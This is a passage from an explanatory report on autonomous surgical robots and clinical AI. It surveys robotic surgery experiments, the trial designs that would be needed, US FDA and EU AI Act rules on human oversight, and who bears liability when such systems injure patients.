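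The surgeon had to tell the robot which phase the operation was in because the robot could not reliably recognise it. The robot's own estimate matched the surgeon's only 25% of the time. So it could make the right movements but often could not identify which ones were needed next. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy.

Their simulations also showed that prediction error alone is a poor test of such systems, because the version of the policy whose predicted movements best matched the surgeon's was one of the most dangerous. As they retrained more of the part that interprets images, the average error fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs that ended in a serious safety violation, usually because an instrument pushed too hard, rose from 6% to 69%.

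Other groups have automated smaller jobs in live animals. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) had a robot hold tissue aside, pick up gauze and clip a blood vessel. The system in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* controlled the camera for entire operations, and surgeons reported a lower workload than with a human assistant. Camera control is a sensible place to start because a badly aimed camera is a nuisance but doesn't cut tissue.

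### Robots that only look autonomous

In July 2026, two humanoid robots at the University of California San Diego made headlines for removing gallbladders from live pigs. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely, as the subheading of Curl's *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (2026) explains. But that headline and ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) could both make a hurried reader think the robots operated by themselves.

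*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports that a senior surgeon controlled the instruments from a console while another surgeon or a clinical fellow assisted beside the pig. A second humanoid held the camera and tissue only briefly. The team clipped the duct and artery by hand, a step that SRT-H had automated, because they had no suitable clip applier for the robot.

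The experiment tested whether a humanoid robot's body is suited to surgery. A humanoid could fit into an ordinary operating room, use instruments made for people and do other hospital work between operations. It isn't yet as good as a dedicated surgical robot such as the da Vinci. In a standard peg-moving training exercise, participants took an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 by hand. During the first pig operation, the team had to set up or reposition the humanoid eight times.

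Cataract surgery replaces the eye's clouded lens. A surgeon operates Horizon Surgical Systems' robot for this surgery from a console, so its use in people is not evidence that a robot can do the surgery alone.

The simplest way to compare these machines is to ask who moves the instruments and who decides what happens next:

| Experiment | Who moved the instruments | Who chose the next step |
|---|---|---|
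| STAR, live pigs | Robot, after a person approved each stitch | Robot, within a plan the operator chose |
| SRT-H, gallbladders outside the body | Robot | Robot |
| Toumai, one live pig | Robot, for nearly all of the procedure | Robot, according to press reports |
| Yee and colleagues, live rabbits | Robot | Surgeon |
| UC San Diego humanoids, live pigs | Surgeon | Surgeon |

### Who should make the decisions?

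Supporters of autonomous surgery mostly expect it to arrive one task at a time. Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, summarises a meeting where surgeons, engineers, companies and American funding agencies concluded that autonomy in medicine will be incremental and centred on people. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* argues that the question is now where autonomy is safe, rather than whether it is useful. It suggests starting with controlling the camera and holding tissue out of the way, since automating these tasks relieves the surgeon of routine work without replacing their judgment.

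Supporters first argue that robots could be more consistent than surgeons, who differ in skill and have bad days. Saeidi and colleagues hope that a robot could give every patient the same standard of stitching. STAR's even stitches on artificial bowel are some evidence for this, but its uneven results in live pigs suggest that differences between patients could still affect the outcome.

The second argument is access to surgery. Wachs describes interest in robots for remote areas, disasters and battlefields, where there may be no surgeon. Even a mediocre robot could be better than nothing for someone who would otherwise die of internal bleeding. ARPA-H has a program to speed up development of autonomous surgical robots.

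Others want surgeons to keep the important decisions even if robots become skilful. In *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, Wang, Bai and Ren (2026) propose a "copilot" that suggests options, monitors the tissue and carries out limited movements, while the surgeon chooses each task and can override the robot immediately. Their stated aim is to improve robots at Levels 2 and 3, not to move towards Levels 4 and 5.

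Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, argue that surgery is too unpredictable for a robot to manage alone, because even routine operations involve unexpected findings. They also argue that surgeons rely on practical knowledge they can't put into words and AI may never be able to replicate.

The argument about unspoken knowledge seems weaker now, because SRT-H learned to place clips from human demonstrations, without anyone having to write down how. The argument about unexpected events is much stronger. A robot learns from what it is shown, and demonstrations on a few dozen healthy pig gallbladders include very few emergencies. The operators could plan a missed grip, but it would be much harder to demonstrate every way an artery might tear.

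Both sides would let a robot do a limited task while a surgeon watches. They disagree mainly about who should choose the next task, and SRT-H's experiment doesn't settle this, because clipping and cutting follow a fairly predictable order. The harder decisions are whether the anatomy is clear enough to clip anything, and when to switch from keyhole surgery to opening the abdomen. Progress may also vary between operations. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* predicts that autonomy will come late to chest surgery, where the lungs move and the largest blood vessels are close by.

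The argument about access also has a problem, because the places that most need an autonomous robot have nobody to take over from it. A torn artery leaves very little time, and a surgeon helping over a video link would depend on a connection that may fail in a disaster or a war. STAR's operator had to adjust a third of the stitches in live pigs, so a robot like that would be of little use without a skilled person nearby. A robot for these places would have to finish almost every operation it started, or at least leave the patient stable when it stopped.

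### What human trials would have to show

Khanna and colleagues call for clinical trials that emphasise how patients do, not just how well the robot performs. For gallbladder removal, the trials would need to be very large because the worst complications are rare. Suppose surgeons injure the main bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations, and a robot does so in 10. If the robot operated on 100 patients in a trial, there would be about a 37% chance of no bile duct injuries, even though the robot was more than three times as likely as surgeons to cause one. At 700,000 operations a year, that difference would mean 4,900 more injured patients.

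A run of 1,000 robotic operations without this injury would put the upper bound at about 0.3%, the assumed rate for surgeons. That isn't a fair test either, because a robot exactly as safe as surgeons would have only a 5% chance of such a run. Randomly assigning patients to a robot or a surgeon would be a better test. The trial would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the injury rate, from 0.3% to 0.6%.

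A surgeon would watch over the early trials, so the results would measure the surgeon and robot together, as in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot. Suppose the robot moves to cut the wrong duct in 2% of operations and the surgeon stops it nine times out of ten. The injury rate would be 0.2%, lower than the 0.3% rate for surgeons, although the robot alone would cause nearly seven times as many injuries as they do. Researchers therefore need to record every intervention and have independent experts judge from the video what would have happened without it. These near misses would also be common enough for researchers to identify a dangerous robot long before the trial had enrolled thousands of patients.

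If the trial excludes people with inflamed gallbladders or scars from earlier surgery, the robot's record will look better than it would in an ordinary hospital. Some bile duct damage becomes apparent only after months, as scar tissue narrows the duct, so researchers would have to follow patients long after they go home.

For remote places, the trial would instead need to compare the robot with the alternatives there, which may be a long journey to a surgeon or no operation at all. A robot that does worse than a good surgeon could still save lives in those places. But the relevant figure would then be the 2%, because nobody would be there to stop the robot.

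## What do the rules require of the human, and who answers for harm?

A surgeon's ability to stop a robot affects both the patient's risk and how the law treats the robot. In the United States, a program that advises doctors can be exempt from federal device regulation if the doctors can check the basis for its advice. The same program may need authorization if it acts alone or advises patients directly. European law instead requires manufacturers to make human oversight possible. After an injury, courts ask what the people nearby could have done to prevent it.

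### Advice that a doctor can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
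3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first condition rules out the systems that read eye photographs, X-rays and skin lesions. The fourth is about human control. In its guidance on decision support, the FDA (2026) recommends that manufacturers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the output alert the doctor to missing or unexpected information about the patient.

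The agency does not think a doctor can review advice properly in an emergency, because there is too little time and automation bias gets worse. It therefore treats a sepsis alert as a device, even though a clinician decides what to do about each one.

The guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022, under which software generally had to offer a list of options. The FDA still considers a single specific answer to fail the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now chooses not to enforce the rules. It also dropped a statement that any risk score for a particular disease made the software a device. Small differences now decide which products it regulates:

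| Software the FDA leaves alone | Change that brings regulation back |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |
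| Chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for back pain after an injury |

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA could withdraw this leniency because it changed its enforcement policy, not its reading of the law. They also ask how far ahead a prediction must be to escape review, since the guidance rules out only 24-hour predictions. The law firm Covington writes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate" or explain how a chatbot for doctors could meet the conditions.

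Allowing single answers could weaken human review. A doctor has to think at least a little to choose from a list, but can accept one suggested drug with a click. The legal test is also whether doctors can review the advice, not whether they do. The dermatologists could check CORA's sources and still gave up some of their own correct answers.

In effect, the exemption substitutes the doctor for premarket testing. Nobody has to show the FDA how often the software is wrong or how often doctors catch its mistakes. That seems acceptable for a program that matches patients to a published guideline, but it is harder to defend for a language model, which can give one patient a sound recommendation and the next a dangerous one.

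### Watches and fitness apps

Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to a disease is not a device under the same law. For other wellness products, such as watches, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets two tests. The manufacturer must intend the product only for general wellness, and the product must be low risk. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology, such as a laser, that could be dangerous without specific controls. The FDA does not examine products that pass both tests, and warns that passing does not prove a product is safe or effective.

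The January 2026 version lets these products measure much more. In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, arguing that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Now a band may use light to estimate blood pressure or blood glucose, as long as the maker sells it only for wellness and it doesn't guide medical decisions. Values that look like clinical ones need validation. A patch that estimates glucose with tiny needles still doesn't qualify, because it pierces the skin.

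If a reading is unusual, the product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, but it must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger expect these limits to confuse people, and they are probably right. Someone told that a doctor's opinion "may be helpful", but not why, can't judge whether to go today or next month.

The running app from the start of the report passes both tests easily. The risk test mainly covers hazards such as needles and lasers, so it does little to protect a heart patient who follows a bad training plan. An app that asked about heart disease and adjusted its targets would be safer for that patient, but its maker might then have to defend it as a medical device. The policy may therefore discourage makers from asking such questions.

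The regulatory status of health chatbots is less certain. The FDA considers software a device if it gives medical recommendations to patients, but under other policies it declines to regulate some of these products. Covington notes that the new guidance contains no policy for chatbots or symptom checkers.

### When a device starts to practise medicine

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, and manufacturers often need only show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III covers the highest-risk devices and usually requires premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must provide much stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness.

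Most surgical robots in hospitals are in Class II. When a surgeon steers the robot, regulators can compare it with the instruments surgeons already use, and the surgeon remains responsible for deciding where to cut. AquaBeam had no close predecessor, so it entered Class II through a separate route for new devices whose risks the FDA can manage with special requirements.

The FDA's device classes don't measure autonomy. Implanted defibrillators are in Class III and several automated insulin systems are in Class II, although both treat patients without anyone approving the treatment first. A robot that removed gallbladders by itself would probably have no close predecessor, so it would start in Class III by default and stay there unless its maker persuaded the FDA to reclassify it.

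In the 2017 editorial that proposed the six levels of surgical autonomy, Yang and colleagues raised the more basic difficulty that a highly autonomous robot would be practising medicine as well as being a device. The FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, for which states license people. The FDA authorizes a device for a stated use, while a medical licence relies on a person's judgment in situations nobody listed beforehand.

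This objection is weaker for narrow tasks. The FDA authorized IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician, and the software didn't need a medical licence. A gallbladder robot would have to make less predictable decisions, such as when to switch to open surgery. Testing it for one stated use would reveal much less about how it would handle a patient unlike any in the test.

AI prescribing already raises the same problem. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner with legal authority to prescribe, and the states decide who has that authority. Utah suspended some of its own rules to allow its pilots, but it didn't license the software as a practitioner. According to Covington, the FDA's guidance doesn't address prescription renewals by AI. As long as a physician approves each renewal, a company could argue that its system is decision support. That argument fails once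 the system renews prescriptions by itself, because no professional reviews its reasoning before the patient gets the drug.

In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act, that would let AI qualify as a prescriber. The state would have to authorize the AI, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorize it. But the bill has no detailed rules on supervision, retesting after an update, or liability. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

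Some states have instead passed laws that protect the human role. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy, and Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates.

Bressman, Shachar and colleagues proposed in 2025 that regulators consider licensing clinical AI somewhat as they license clinicians. Licensing would let a state approve a prescribing system for a short list of drugs at first, extend the list as evidence accumulates, and suspend the licence after a serious mistake. The comparison with doctors fails when the software is updated, because the new version may differ enough from the one that was tested to need a new exam.

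### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most medical devices that use AI fall into this category because an outside body must assess them before sale. A recent amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrows the category, for example by excluding components that only add convenience or improve performance.

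Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
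- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who can see that a dose is wrong but needs a manager's permission to stop the pump would not have the necessary authority.

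These duties do not apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the July 2026 amendment set two new start dates. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. The earlier date may apply to software for emergency patient triage, which the AI Act also lists among the stand-alone systems.

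Many devices could stay exempt from the duties for much longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a surgical robot in 2029 whose maker never had to comply with Article 14.

The manufacturers wanted an exemption. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) complains that industrial AI got one and medical devices did not. Manufacturers may still get something similar through a separate reform of medical device law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* calls the proposal a "disruptive shift".

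According to Taylor Wessing, the reform would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Under the amendment for industrial machinery, Article 14 no longer applies directly, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. If the reform treated medical devices the same way, the duty of human oversight could remain, but its content would depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

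The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December. Member states' governments must also agree to any change. Germany's association of technical inspection bodies has warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)). Article 14 is currently due to apply to manufacturers in August 2028, but they can't be sure it will still apply to them directly by then.

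### Can anyone meet these duties?

A manufacturer can satisfy much of Article 14 with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias, an override function and a stop button. None of these ensures that the overseer will catch a mistake. The trial of physicians trained in AI in Pakistan suggests that people can know about automation bias and still be subject to it.

The duty to allow overrides is easy to meet in software, but meeting it is weak evidence of safety, because people also override good advice, as the dermatologists did with CORA.

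A stop button works well for a machine such as AquaBeam, because the surgeon is watching and halting the water jet is usually safe. It works badly for an implanted defibrillator, which acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and for an insulin pump, which has no single state that is always safe. The words "appropriate and proportionate" presumably mean that such devices don't need a stop button, but then the useful human control is the doctor's earlier choice of settings.

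The assessment bodies could make Article 14 much stronger by taking the word "effectively" literally. They could ask the manufacturer to plant errors in a realistic test with ordinary users, then measure how many errors the users catch, how many correct outputs they wrongly change and how long they take to react. Article 14 doesn't specify such a test, and without one, an assessor may know that a hospital has an overseer but not whether the overseer makes patients safer.

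### One injury, three arrangements

Suppose a patient's main bile duct is cut by mistake during gallbladder removal, and repairing it requires major surgery. Under American law, the patient could bring two main kinds of claim. In a *negligence* claim, the patient must show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. A court compares a surgeon's care with that of a reasonably competent surgeon in the same situation. In a *product liability* claim, the patient must show that a product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings.

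In the first arrangement, software colours the ducts on the surgeon's screen and wrongly labels the main bile duct as the one to cut. The surgeon accepts the label and cuts. The surgeon is the obvious defendant, because careful surgeons confirm the anatomy themselves before cutting. The software's maker will argue that the surgeon was supposed to check. Courts also generally let device makers fulfil their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The patient could still win against the maker by showing, for example, that the maker knew of the error and did not disclose it.

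A surgeon who rejects good advice may also face a claim, but a doctor who follows standard practice is usually safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something unusual. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that the law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

In the second arrangement, a robot places the clips and makes the cut while the surgeon watches. It turns towards the wrong duct, and the surgeon has two seconds to stop it. The negligence claim against the surgeon now depends on what a reasonable supervisor could have done in that time. If the robot had displayed its next move for ten seconds while the surgeon was looking at a phone, that claim is strong. If the robot gave no warning, the claim against its maker looks much stronger.

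The hospital could also be liable, either as the surgeon's employer or for failing to train the staff. In a 2017 case about the da Vinci robot, the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, not just the surgeon who used it. A jury may divide the blame. If it awards $1 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the surgeon, the surgeon's share is $300,000. Some states, however, let the patient collect the full $1 million from any one defendant.

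In the third arrangement, the robot operates with no surgeon in control. The patient can't sue the robot, and there is no supervisor whose conduct a court could compare with that of a reasonable supervisor. The patient could argue that the hospital should not have used the robot or that the maker sold a defective product, but a defect may be hard to prove. If surgeons cut the wrong duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations and the robot does so at the same rate, the maker can argue that the robot works as well as the accepted alternative. Even the maker's engineers may be unable to explain why software that learned from demonstrations chose the wrong duct.

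A new EU directive on product liability makes such claims easier. It explicitly covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

In the United States, stricter federal review could make compensation harder to get. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval of a Class III device blocks many state-law claims against its maker. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), most such claims survive for devices that the FDA cleared as equivalent to an older one. A patient injured by one of today's Class II robots can therefore usually sue the maker. If a fully autonomous robot had to get premarket approval, an injured patient might have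 no supervising surgeon to sue and few claims left against the maker.

### Developers who accept liability

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance to pay for its system's mistakes. Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, has said it takes responsibility for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI should do the same. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from its AI.

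This seems fair because the family doctor whose clinic uses the eye test can't check the result, while the developer can improve the software. It also gives the developer a financial reason to find errors early.

The promise still needs a precise definition of a mistake, and a clinic should check what that definition covers. In the example clinic with 200 cases of diabetic eye disease, software with 87% sensitivity misses 26 of them while performing as its maker told the FDA it would. If the developer pays only for defects, those 26 patients may get nothing. If it pays for every miss that leads to loss of sight, the arrangement is closer to insurance, and the developer will add the cost to the price of the test.

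### Who gets the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing emergency.

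The surgeon with two seconds to stop the robot could easily become a moral crumple zone, and so could the Therac-25 operator who pressed the key to proceed while the screen showed too small a dose. Elish relies on case histories, which can't show how often this happens, and some supervisors deserve the blame they get. A fair judgment depends on whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm.

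Bernstein and colleagues tested part of this question in a 2025 experiment. About 1,300 American adults acted as mock jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer and was being sued. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. These are the approximate shares of jurors who sided with the patient:

| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
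|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The AI's findings hurt the radiologist's defence when they were right, and helped little when the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist. The differences between the first two rows were not statistically significant. Some jurors were also told that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. This made them more lenient towards the radiologist, especially in the brain bleed case, where the share siding with the patient fell back to about half.

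The participants read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, so the percentages probably wouldn't carry over to a courtroom. The experiment also covered only missed diagnoses, so it can't show how jurors would treat a surgeon who failed to stop a robot.

Even so, a radiologist who heard about these results would have a reason to stop overriding the AI. Suppose it flags 100 scans, half of them wrongly, and the radiologist correctly dismisses 45 of the 50 false alarms but also dismisses five real cases. Those five patients could sue and use the AI's correct finding as evidence. The radiologist could avoid this by ordering more tests for everyone the AI flagged, but then 45 more healthy people would have tests they didn't need. A hospital that measures its AI's false alarm rate, and can show it to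 a jury, gives its radiologists a better defence for using their own judgment.
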